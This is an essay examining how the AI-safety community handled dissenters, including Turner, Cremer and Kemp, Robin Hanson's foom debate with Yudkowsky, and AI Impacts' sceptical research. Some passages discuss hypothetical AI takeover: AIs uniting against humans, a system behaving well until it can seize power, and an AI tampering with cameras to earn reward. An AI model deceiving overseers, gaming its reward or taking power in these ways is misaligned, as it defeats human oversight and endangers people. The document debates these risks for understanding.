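GiveWell documented the effect of one criticism it received. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant won $1,000 for arguing that GiveWell had overestimated how long the benefits of deworming last. GiveWell agreed that accounting for the decay in benefits would lower its estimate, and said that doing so earlier would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants.

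For AI risk, the equivalent would be a researcher publishing a probability before and after reading a critique and naming the critique as the reason for the change, or a funder saying which grants it would no longer make. The argument for gradual takeoff should have produced evidence like this. Alexander reasoned that the slower someone expects takeoff to be, the less they should work on perfecting every technical detail in advance and the more they should work on steering governments and companies. A funder that came to accept Christiano's view should have moved money toward the latter kind of work. Much of the field did turn to policy and to experiments on existing models, but capable language models arrived in the same years, and people would probably have studied them whatever they thought about takeoff. To tell the two causes apart, we would need the reasons funders wrote down at the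 time.

The contest's organisers tried something similar with a winning entry that Sempere had shared only with the organisation it criticised. They encouraged him to report within 12 months how the organisation had responded, or to publish the critique if it had not dealt with his main claims.

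## The case that dissenters were pushed to the margins

Some dissenters say the community punished them for disagreeing, and prizes and popular critiques mean little to them. They describe losing friends and mentors, fearing for their grants, or finding the comments so unpleasant that they stopped reading them. Some had research jobs in the field and long records on its forums when they said this, so it is hard to dismiss them as newcomers who hadn't understood the arguments.

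### Turner leaves LessWrong

Alex Turner had written about 120 posts on LessWrong and a doctoral thesis on alignment. His early work gave formal reasons to expect AI systems to seek power, and he later turned against several of the arguments it had supported. He also objected that people in the community often argued by analogy, for example between training an AI and the evolution of humans, without showing that the two processes work alike in the way the argument needs.

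In November 2024 Turner moved his writing to his own website. In *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home* (2024), he wrote that he no longer wanted to be on LessWrong because the site and parts of the rationalist community around it fell below his standards for discourse, truth-seeking, charity and community health. He left most of the explanation for later. He also offered $50 to anyone who caught him using an unsupported analogy on the new site, since he thought criticism was easy and wanted to hold himself to the same standard.

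Turner planned to keep cross-posting to LessWrong but not to read the comments, with a few exceptions. When a reader asked why, he answered that they had been a source of "anxious and/or irritated rumination". The other replies were friendly. One reader, claiming to speak for the whole site, was sad to see him go, and much of the discussion was about web design. These readers clearly didn't want him to leave, but they showed little curiosity about what he thought was wrong with LessWrong.

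Turner made a fuller statement in LessWrong comments from mid-2025 onwards, after speaking to about ten people about their own experiences. "Speaking out against powerful people is costly," he wrote. He thought people who did so could lose jobs, invitations to important events and funding, and that junior researchers might worry about annoyed moderators holding back their future work on the Alignment Forum. He added that readers scrutinize the motives of anyone who complains and treat signs of distress as irrationality.

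In 2023 Turner and others complained about how MIRI's Nate Soares treated people, a matter of personal conduct rather than AI risk. In *Related discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI research*, Soares told a former member of MIRI's operations staff that he thought their descriptions were accurate but lacked context, and that he wished the experience had not been a bad one. Turner acknowledged that some of Soares's colleagues had been fine working with him. When the subject came up again in 2025, another user accused Turner of holding a grudge, which he denied. Soares blocked Turner, who called it retaliation for sharing unfavourable information.

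Someone who fully accepted the basic case could have made the same complaint and met the same response. But AI safety is a small field, and some of the people who made its best-known arguments also run its institutes, so attacking an argument can feel like attacking someone powerful. People who dispute those arguments may therefore face some of the consequences Turner describes. He doesn't show that they do, and he names no job, grant or invitation that he lost because of his views on AI.

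Turner also remained in the field, and works on alignment at Google DeepMind. An undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Alex Turner*, quotes him as thinking that AI "will go very wrong by default". His case is good evidence that LessWrong drove away a productive contributor, but weaker evidence that his conclusions were the reason, because the complaints he spelled out were about how people argued and behaved.

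### Cremer and Kemp's paper

In December 2021 Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both had research jobs connected to effective altruism, published a paper arguing that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method. They thought the field relied too heavily on a "techno-utopian approach", which treats an enormous, technologically advanced future as the main thing at stake. They wanted more varied researchers and more democratic decisions about which risks to take.

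They criticized the study of existential risk in general. They did not dispute the basic case about AI, and Cremer wrote that "of course" people should work on existential risk, so neither was an optimist in the sense used here. Their experience matters because they worked among the same funders and institutes as many AI safety researchers.

Cremer described that experience on the EA Forum in *Democratising Risk* (2021). The published paper was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and she and Kemp had sought out about half of those reviewers because they expected scepticism. She wrote that she and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disagreements over whether to publish, whether funders would turn against them and their institutions, and whether the scholars they criticised would be upset.

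According to Cremer, some reviewers told her and her co-author that the field already welcomed criticism, then tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars warned in private that criticising central figures could cut off money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer did not know whether they were right. Other people thanked the pair for saying what they would not dare to write, and some who agreed with the paper asked not to be named. Cremer also thanked the many effective altruists who had judged the paper on its arguments and improved it.

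Cremer's strongest argument was that reviewers had demanded far more proof from this paper than the field asked of ideas it liked. Her example was differential technological development, the proposal to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, which she said the field had adopted with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. Comparing standards of proof is close to the right test, but these two cases aren't well matched, because a paper that criticizes named colleagues will usually get a closer reading than a proposal that offends nobody.

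She also reported that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. That could reflect tribal loyalty, or committed members could have been more likely to hold the views under attack and to know the counterarguments. With only about 20 reviewers, it would be hard to tell these explanations apart.

### What the funders and critics answered

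The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, wrote that he was sorry about what the authors had gone through and offered to help fund in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas. One grantmaker said that such criticisms "wouldn't count as a black mark" in his funding decisions. Another commenter said that whoever had warned the authors about angry funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, also wanted to pay for critiques.

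These statements don't prove much about past decisions, because a funder who intended to punish critics would be unlikely to say so. They do make later retaliation more embarrassing. But the senior scholars' fear could do harm even if it was baseless, since a researcher who expects to lose a grant for speaking out will keep just as quiet whether or not that expectation is correct.

The most prominent objection to the paper was that it was badly argued. A commenter called Rubi said it tried to cover too much, and that it called the case for differential technological development unclear without presenting that case. Rubi thought it was a terrible sign if people lost funding for criticising the dominant view, but perfectly proper if they lost it for poor criticism. Rubi later added that this paper was well within acceptable limits and that nobody should lose funding over it. Cremer answered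 that the paper was meant to list open questions, and that one academic who read a draft had advised both narrowing and broadening it. She was disappointed that readers had given so many votes to a reply she found vague.

Other readers thought "Democratising Risk" misrepresented Bostrom. It cited his "vulnerable world hypothesis" as an argument for extreme surveillance, but he had offered it as a hypothesis and discussed the dangers of surveillance at some length. Cremer replied that what mattered was who read Bostrom's work and how they took it, not whether he was only speculating. She pointed out that he had published it in a policy journal and promoted the idea in public interviews. The objection and the reply both seem fair, and they show why it is so hard to separate a critic's treatment from the quality of the critique. Reviewers who found real errors and reviewers who wanted to protect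 a funder could both have advised against publishing yet.

Emile Torres, a fierce public critic of the movement, later revealed that they had co-written an earlier draft, which might instead explain the paper's reception. When a commenter raised this possibility, Cremer replied that the people she had complained about knew nothing of Torres's involvement, and that by then it was a completely different paper. She and Kemp had parted from Torres because they wanted a different tone and different content, and because they knew many effective altruists would discount anything with Torres's name on it.

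In the same reply, she wrote that effective altruists had "so far been kind" to her since publication, and that she hoped her example would encourage others to speak. This is consistent with her original post, which complained about what happened in private before the paper came out, because the kindness came afterwards and largely in public. People who saw only the public response would have had a much better impression of the community than she did.

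An anonymous user in the thread also expected open disagreement to destroy any chance of a job or grant from effective altruist organisations. The same user hinted that Rubi was secretly a well-known academic, which both Rubi and the academic denied, and a moderator warned the user for rudeness. If the user later failed to find work in the field, they might blame their opinions even if employers gave rudeness as the reason. In 2023 another forum member wrote in *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* that the presence of throwaway accounts was a signal that "we're failing at something", but noted that people used them for many different reasons.

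### Ignored, or considered and rejected

Michael Plant, a philosopher who studies wellbeing, wrote under Cremer's post that he had raised the importance of mental health and self-reported happiness with GiveWell about once a year since 2015. He said that until 2021 staff dismissed the idea with vague objections that seemed to change each time, and he thought they considered him a crank. He could not answer GiveWell's doubts because it had published almost nothing about them, and other people took its silence as a reason not to listen to him.

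A researcher at Open Philanthropy, which Plant had not dealt with before 2021, had already explained in the same thread that he looked into the subject in 2015, found weak measures and unconvincing studies, and moved on. He had read Plant's work over the years and disagreed with it. Plant wished the researcher had said so at the time.

This dispute was about global health, but the problem is general. An organisation can study a critic's argument and reject it for good reasons, but the critic will still feel shut out if nobody tells them. By the definition used here, that isn't marginalisation, because the organisation rejected the argument on its merits. But it isn't engagement either, and the critic has no way of knowing from outside whether they were marginalised.

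### Academics outside the circle

The complaint of insularity is broader because it includes people who never got into the field. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, describes a field that built its own system for training researchers, funding them and publishing their work. The article appeared soon after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so the article is also a small example of the community funding criticism of itself.

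Academics did some of the excluding. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

Safety researchers also made their field hard to enter. Many skip journals and conferences because they think peer review is too slow, which leaves academics with fewer chances to scrutinise their work. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to join the Alignment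 Forum. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a research team, admitted that it was much easier to take someone he already knew.

Transformer reports that a tight circle of donors connected to effective altruism funds many of the programmes that train new researchers, and that people in the field often live with, work with and date each other. It also cites a paper on scheming that raises the concern that a close-knit group of worried researchers will see "rogue" behaviour too readily. The paper treats the risk as serious and calls for better evidence.

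Doubters can be rare even if nobody rejects them for their conclusions. Altair's vetting also applies to strangers who expect AI to kill everyone. But if people mostly hire and fund their friends, and those friends mostly accept the basic case for AI risk, there will be few doubters. The AI companies may instead favor optimism. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff there faced a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

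### The people who are missing

All of this evidence is testimony, with no comparison group. Nobody has shown that optimists leave LessWrong more often than pessimists do, or that they get worse comments on equally good posts. People also leave forums because they change jobs, have children, get bored, or come to doubt the danger and no longer think the subject is worth their time.

Defenders of the third account reply that a survey of the community can't settle the matter, because the people treated worst have already left. Imagine that a hundred members come to doubt the basic case. Fifty meet hostility and leave. The other fifty get a fair hearing, but ten lose interest and leave too. A survey of the remaining forty would find that all of them felt fairly treated, although half of the original hundred did not.

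This is a serious objection to citing contented dissenters as proof of openness, but it doesn't show that many people were driven out. In the same example, someone who counted all sixty people who left as victims would be wrong about ten of them, and in real life that share could be far larger. Collecting stories from people with grievances, as Turner did, has the opposite bias to surveying those who stayed.

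People who never spoke up are even harder to count. There would be few suppressed critiques to point to whether fear had silenced people or nobody was afraid. The private messages to Cremer and Kemp are useful because they show that at least some people agreed with the paper but hid their agreement.

A researcher could learn more by writing to everyone who regularly posted about AI risk in 2020 and has since stopped, and asking pessimists and optimists the same questions about why they stopped. If both groups had left at similar rates and for similar reasons, the most likely explanation would be that posting on LessWrong is tiring regardless of one's views.

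## Robin Hanson's argument against a sudden takeover by AI

Robin Hanson has argued since 2008 against "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself very rapidly. His case has barely changed, which makes it useful for tracing how the community's response to one critic shifted over the years. He doubts that one project will get far ahead of everyone else, though he has never denied that AI will transform the world.

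### From blog posts to a book

Hanson and Yudkowsky held their 2008 debate in a long series of posts. They argued again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and Hanson returned to the subject in a 2014 post, according to Dai and Crowley's LessWrong entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

In 2013 MIRI published the whole exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson, its best-known critic, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, with Hanson's name first. The book contains the original posts, guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman, a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky. It is 730 pages long, according to a review on Haggstrom's blog (2013).

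Haggstrom's review shows that Hanson and Yudkowsky both held radical views. Hanson expected people to learn to copy human brains into software, which would make minds cheap to duplicate and quickly upend the labour market and the economy. Yudkowsky gave more weight to foom, the rapid self-improvement of an AI, and thought it might take only weeks or even hours.

### Why one project should not outrun the world

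Hanson's first premise is that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning it seldom comes in a few huge chunks. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he said that the most cited papers in every academic field account for a fairly small share of all citations, and that the performance of the best locomotives has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a lump, but thought computing had produced lumps of that size for 70 years.

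Hanson expects intelligence to be a large collection of tools, most of them good for particular jobs. If so, no single insight would turn a weak system into an all-powerful one. He said he would change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important part of their architecture.

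His next premise is that one venture's gains spread to others, because rivals copy a good method or find their own. A foom therefore requires one venture to keep its key innovation to itself throughout its explosive growth.

Hanson counts three great accelerations in growth, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In *AI risk, again* (Hanson, 2023), he grants that each probably came from a single innovation, but points out that large parts of the world of the time grew together. He extrapolates from these to expect another transition sometime in the next few centuries, probably because of AI. It would last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months, compared with his estimate of every fifteen years now. He argues that a decade is plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal that a system isn't doing what its owners want.

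So Hanson predicts explosive growth. What he doubts is that it would all happen in one place.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky's central reply was that earlier growth came from human brains that stayed much the same. Better tools helped people invent more tools, but did not redesign their brains. An AI that improves its own ability to improve itself removes that limit, so he thought trends from the human era were of little use for predicting what happens next.

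He compared this to a nuclear pile. Suppose each improvement leads to *k* further improvements of the same size. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement eventually yields two in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on), and if *k* is 0.9 it yields ten. Once *k* reaches 1 the total has no limit, and above 1 it grows faster and faster. A small step in design could therefore make an enormous difference, even if the steps before it looked ordinary.

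Hanson can accept this arithmetic, because a whole economy is also a feedback loop. He asks why the loop should be contained within one project, when that project depends on everyone else's chips, tools and ideas. Yudkowsky answered that it would be hard for AIs with different designs to share improvements, and that human evolution had already shown how a modest change to a brain can greatly increase its abilities.

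One of Hanson's later readers made the evolutionary argument more forcefully, pointing out that a few thousand people in East Africa took over the world, and the other human species disappeared except for some shared genes. Farming and industry also began in small populations. This is a good objection to Hanson's claim that large parts of the world grew together, but those takeovers took from generations to many thousands of years, so they are better evidence that a small group can win than that it can win suddenly.

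Yudkowsky later wrote that deep learning had generalised much faster and earlier than in the view he had defended against Hanson. He took this as a reason to think an AI might take off without first being far above human level.

### Why not wait?

By 2019 Hanson's main practical conclusion was that most work on AI risk was premature. He told his interviewers, Asya Bergal and Robert Long, to imagine asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war or social media addiction. He argued that those people would have known too little to help, and that anyone who waits also has more money to spend later. He agreed that starting early would be justified if foom were likely, because nobody could act once it began. But he had noticed people distancing themselves from foom, and hadn't heard many other reasons for urgency.

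Bergal suggested that it takes time to build a field of experts. Hanson replied that building one only helps if it will be ready roughly when people need it, and he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. If it could arrive all at once at any moment, with an average wait of 200 years, the chance each year would be half a percent, which he agreed was high enough to act on. But if progress comes in small steps, and 70 years of work have brought researchers halfway, they are very unlikely to cover the other half in five years.

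That last inference depends on a roughly constant pace of progress. If total progress instead doubles every five years, a field that took 70 years to get halfway will finish in five more. Hanson's own forecast of accelerating growth should have made him more cautious.

Hanson also complained that people worried about AI didn't engage with their critics. He wanted them to say whether AI would look imminent to someone judging only from the outside, and how many of the people who agreed with them shared their reasons. The one recent exchange he cited had gone badly. He had read a post by Christiano as claiming that cleverer agents are harder for their employers to control, and objected that economists who study the problem haven't found this. Christiano replied that he hadn't claimed this, which left Hanson "baffled".

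In June 2022 the complaint became more personal. Hanson (2022) wrote in *Why not wait on AI risk?* that he had once been part of the conversation, but that the others in it had not engaged him in years. He still wanted people to "help show me what I'm missing", a line that *Robin Hanson asks "Why Not Wait On AI Risk?"* quoted on LessWrong.

The best answer came from a commenter in *Linkpost*, a forum thread about the essay. They began by saying they weren't motivated to engage with Hanson at all. They thought he was giving his own argument for safety instead of finding a flaw in the arguments for risk. Plenty of people who expected gradual progress, such as Christiano, still feared that AIs would seize power. The commenter was evidently Daniel Kokotajlo, since they called his scenario "What 2026 Looks Like" their own work. He later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

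Hanson evidently replied that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against people. The two debated the example of horses, which lost out to humans partly because they couldn't coordinate. Hanson pointed out that horses didn't build humans, or bring each human into horse society to serve a particular horse.

Kokotajlo answered by imagining an island, Atlantis, whose people hire European workers from 1500 onwards but forbid themselves to understand European ideas. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run almost everything. He thought it absurd to expect the Atlanteans to stay in charge, even though the Europeans arrived as servants and the change was gradual. He argued that different AIs might want different things and still find it easiest to join forces against humans first, as European empires conquered other peoples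 while fighting each other.

This argument addresses Hanson's position directly, because it ends in disaster even with gradual change and many competing AIs. Its weak point is the analogy. The Europeans in the story already share a culture and have homelands of their own, whereas companies would build each AI, test it and replace it if it misbehaved. The story shifts the disagreement to whether those companies could reliably make an AI loyal, but it doesn't settle that question, which is the problem the whole field is working on.

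### The 2023 essays

Hanson returned to the subject in March 2023, prompted by chatbots. In *AI risk, again*, he restated his case and added that regulation inspired by fear might stop AI for good instead of delaying it, as he thought had happened with nuclear power. A critic who called his insights on other subjects astonishing soon published a detailed response, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*.

The critic asked what justified Hanson's extrapolation from economic history. Nobody, the critic argued, would use the length of past economic transitions to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity; they would work out what the bomb does. Another reader noted that three transitions are very few data points. But the critic had no alternative estimate of how fast AI would improve, and Hanson evidently pointed this out in the comments, writing, "You only appeal to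 uncertainty."

Hanson's strongest comment was that critics can't use an AI's superintelligence to explain why its owners fail to notice its early growth, because it only becomes superintelligent after that growth. Another commenter replied that the AI doesn't need to outwit its owners, because companies had no good measure of dangerous abilities and no automatic way to stop training when one appeared. Even a careful company might continue because its rivals were close behind. Hanson thought a firm would soon notice from its revenue if customers were angry. That is true of a faulty product, but the worry is about a system that behaves well until it can take over.

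In April Hanson published "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" in the magazine *Quillette*. Panickssery (2023) posted extracts to the EA Forum, where they scored 41. Hanson put the chance of a foom disaster at much less than one percent, because it requires so many unusual things to happen together. An AI must find a far faster way to improve itself that works across many tasks and keeps working through huge gains. It must also become an agent, its goals must change radically, and its owners must miss all this.

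If a sudden takeover requires six conditions, and each has a 40 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six is about 0.4 percent. Commenters argued that the AI's goals don't need to change, because training may instil bad goals from the start, and they thought several of the other conditions were likely. With five conditions at 70 percent each, the chance is about 17 percent. The result depends almost entirely on these assumptions, and Hanson based his on how rarely past technologies had behaved this way.

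Others complained that Hanson had caricatured people who worry about AI by implying that they refused for no good reason to wait for better information. Their reason is that the first serious failure might be the last. Hanson knew that argument well, so the complaint seems fair.

### How the claims look in late 2026

Hanson has done worst on timing. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These are forecasts, and the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, is hardly a neutral judge of Hanson.

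Recent AI progress also counts against Hanson's argument. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Todd was more optimistic about progress than most, and had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. Hanson had advised people to trust experienced AI researchers over excited onlookers. Todd found that AI experts beat superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, but still underestimated progress.

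The evidence so far favors Hanson on suddenness. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* and Hanson's other critics defended the possibility of a sudden jump, but nobody has seen a system go from weak to all-powerful in days or weeks. Progress has come through many models, each somewhat better than the last. But Yudkowsky's *k* might not pass 1 until AI can do most AI research by itself, which is still to come if the AI Futures Project is right. Both Hanson and Yudkowsky would have predicted smooth progress up to that point.

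The lack of a dominant AI company also supports Hanson's argument. In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson observed that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the front, and the best Chinese models that anyone can download were some months behind. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. The two companies had grown extraordinarily fast, but this revenue was less than a thousandth of the world economy. However, a few months' lead could matter a great deal if progress became fast enough, and companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves.

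*Foom Update* also stated that AI systems at the time had done "basically zero" self-improvement. That is no longer true of the field. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. One of Hanson's readers had suggested in 2022 that self-improvement would happen through people, with better AI tools helping researchers build better AI. This fits what happened better than either a machine rewriting itself alone or Hanson's picture of AI as one more gradually improving industry.

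Several of Hanson's claims remain untested. Nobody knows whether a lab that used AI to greatly speed up its research could keep its lead, whether AIs with different owners would cooperate against people, or whether the owners would notice a dangerous change in time. His prediction of a decade-long transition is also untested, because the economy has not begun doubling every few months.

### Why people stopped replying

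In a 2023 LessWrong thread, a commenter who did not expect foom said that MIRI had tended not to engage with Hanson's arguments and that they had seen little discussion of his recent article. They suspected that LessWrong sided with Yudkowsky partly because people who doubted foom got "heavily downvoted", and gave their own first comment in the thread as an example.

Another commenter resented the charge, pointing to the original debate and everything people had written about it since. They agreed that much of LessWrong now sided with Yudkowsky over Hanson, and wrote that Hanson's views "seem increasingly silly as time goes on". They thought those views had been much more plausible a decade earlier, before large general-purpose models appeared and people came to expect human-level AI sooner. In their view, the live debate was now between Yudkowsky and people like Christiano.

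The same commenter conceded that selection effects "tilt the table towards foom here", and apologised. But they pointed out that the other person's first comment, which questioned whether a single AI would end up in charge, had many upvotes, and that readers had disagreed using LessWrong's separate agreement vote. The two votes are supposed to work that way, so this weakens the complaint considerably. The commenter also offered to rebut Hanson's article point by point if it might change the other person's mind, but the other person declined, not wanting to waste their time.

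They were closer to Hanson on speed than the word "silly" suggests. They expected AI to take a little over three years to go from doing 20 percent of research and development to doing all of it, and they put the chance that several groups would be competing as high as 80 percent. Even so, they thought the AIs would probably join together against humans. By then, most people expected a gradual takeoff but still didn't feel safe, so Hanson's best argument no longer addressed what they feared most.

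Hanson was already complaining of neglect in 2019 and 2022, before the first popular chatbots, and most of the evidence against his predicted timing came later. His failed forecasts therefore can't explain how the neglect began, but they do help explain why his standing didn't recover.

His position outside the field is also a poor explanation, since people who wrote on these questions knew who he was. He was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), and Open Philanthropy later funded his work on AI scenarios. The way he communicated may have mattered more. Even a sympathetic reader thought it might put people off, and that he and LessWrong were talking past each other.

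Hanson seems to have lost readers mainly because the argument changed. He kept returning to foom while his opponents moved to dangers that didn't need it, and he answered those less fully. When he did take part, people still replied at length, including a commenter who had just said he wasn't motivated to, so the community doesn't seem to have been mainly punishing him for his conclusion. But that commenter's admission about the tilted table means the conclusion probably lost him some readers too.

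## AI Impacts: sceptical research from inside the community

Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, collects evidence on questions that people in AI safety otherwise argue about from intuition. Insiders had good reasons to take its sceptical findings seriously, because its researchers thought AI might be dangerous, published results that surprised them, and disagreed with each other. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of four main authors on the group's study of sudden technological progress, argued against Hanson in 2022 and later forecast that powerful AI would arrive very soon.

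### Sudden jumps in history

Part of the dispute over fast takeoff is about how often technology leaps ahead of its past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measured each leap by how many years of progress at the previous rate it delivered at once. The investigation classed a leap as large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result plainly broke from it.

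Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance but only when very cold, are a good example. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the record at 35 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1986, after a long period of rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic worked at 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took only one, so the researchers counted it as a jump of 140 years.

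AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of sudden jumps in progress, many in answer to questions on Facebook and Quora. The group examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and an Egyptian pyramid. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one such jump. These jumps were more common than Grace (2020) had expected. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace reported that they accounted for about 14 percent of progress in an average trend, although the chance of one in any given year was only about 0.1 percent.

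The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so these figures are something like an upper bound. Neither of the two AI trends they studied, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, jumped by even ten years' worth of progress. Anyone who predicts a sudden leap in AI therefore needs a reason specific to AI.

A leap on one measure may also matter less than it seems. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per kilogram. But AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 to build per ton of TNT it could replace, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Jumps were much more common in features like size than in measures of how well something did its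 job.

Still, the study also offers some support for fast takeoff. Planes improved gradually from 1903 but had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly that far without stopping. By then planes were so much faster than ships that the record speed roughly quadrupled. AI might likewise improve gradually for years and then suddenly speed up research once it can do the whole job without people.

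Grace (2015) pointed out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to a nuclear pile was about how quickly a single pile goes from almost inert to extremely reactive, not how much more powerful bombs were than TNT. We can't learn much about that speed from the history of explosives.

The study measures jumps by how many years ahead of the trend they are, which also works poorly for AI because AI already improves so fast. If an ability doubles every year, a system a thousand times better than expected is only about ten years ahead of the trend, which is the smallest jump the study counted. Smooth but extremely fast growth wouldn't count as a jump at all. So the study can provide evidence that a sudden leap is unlikely, but it can't rule out a takeoff too fast for people to control.

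### Researchers who expected AI to be safe

In 2019 Asya Bergal, Robert Long and others at AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively hopeful about AI: Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and Robin Hanson. In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Bergal (2020) found that all five seemed to expect gradual progress. They were often optimistic because they believed people would fix problems as they appeared.

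In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave an "extremely rough" 90 percent chance that AI would not wipe out humanity by working against it, even without further preventive work by people worried about the long-term future. He thought AI systems would fail in small ways before they failed catastrophically, and that researchers would learn from the small failures instead of patching the system and releasing it again. He also expected more powerful systems to be easier to understand, because they would rely on concepts that people also use. He said he would be much more worried if AI could suddenly jump from twice as capable as a human to 10,000 times as capable.

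Bergal noticed that many of the arguments didn't depend on technical knowledge of the safety problems. Whether a company will fix a dangerous product or hide the fault is a question about institutions, and Bergal thought economists or sociologists might answer it better than safety researchers. If so, the community's technical experts had less of an advantage over outside critics than they might have assumed.

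A reader on the EA Forum objected to calling these people optimists, because a 10 percent chance of extinction is enormous. The objection is fair, since most of them were optimistic only by comparison with MIRI and still wanted people to work on safety. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, Gleave argued that AI researchers weren't paying enough attention to building reliable systems, and that some technical problems might appear with little warning.

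The interviewees also complained, unprompted, that people in the field didn't engage with each other enough. Shah had no clear idea why MIRI still expected a fast takeoff. Gleave was bothered by not knowing why others had reached different conclusions. Christiano said that even effective altruists who had tried hard to understand MIRI's view mostly hadn't managed it. Their confusion counts against the claim that the community had already settled these arguments and critics just needed to read more. Punishment for dissent is an unlikely explanation for it, because these were respected people in the field.

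Disagreement inside the field may have been easy to miss. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition to the standard views than expected.

### Sixteen gaps in the argument

Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", from August 2022, lists sixteen gaps in the argument. Two are about whether AI will pursue goals, four about whether those goals will be bad, nine about whether AI could overpower us, and one about the argument as a whole. For each gap, Grace described what the world might look like if it turned out to matter. Grace hadn't reviewed the literature and thought other people might already have filled some of the gaps.

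Katja Grace's essay appeared on LessWrong on 14 October. Five days later, the alignment researchers Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argued that most of the gaps she saw in the case for AI x-risk had answers elsewhere or disappeared when the case was stated slightly differently.

Grace's best objection to the first step is that "pursuing goals" can mean two things. A utility maximiser always does whatever best serves a fixed goal, so it has a reason to seize anything useful. But a system can also reliably produce a result without searching for every possible way to get more of it. Grace imagined a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. It would have no reason to invent strange new ways of tidying, or to rebuild itself as a better maximiser. If maximisers are as dangerous as people fear, customers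 should prefer less zealous systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules.

Jenner and Treutlein replied that the distinction stops helping when the task is hard enough. A system that achieves something humanity currently can't must do it in a new way, and most new ways of achieving very difficult things involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. They expected competition to keep making the tasks harder. If one party uses AI to win elections, for instance, its rival needs an AI that can beat the first party's.

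This is a good answer for elections but not for everything. Someone who proves an open conjecture in mathematics has done something nobody could do before, without manipulating anyone. The two researchers believed that making the world permanently safe from dangerous AI would be hard enough to require a dangerous system, but conceded that this belief rested on "fuzzy intuitions".

On the second step, Grace argued that an AI's values don't have to match ours exactly. People's values differ too, and we don't usually consider that a catastrophe. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because a future designed without one part of it, such as our dislike of boredom, could be terrible. Grace compared this to leaving the nose off a face, which a child drawing from memory might do but AI systems trained on photographs almost never do.

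Jenner and Treutlein agreed that some errors are harmless. If an AI scores every possible future out of 100 and is never more than one point off the true value, the future it scores highest can be at most two points worse than the best one available. But they expected a different kind of error, in which the AI scores ordinary situations correctly and a few unusual ones wildly wrong. For example, if people reward an AI whenever their cameras show that all is well, tampering with the cameras would also get the full reward. An AI that searches widely for the highest score is likely to find that mistake.

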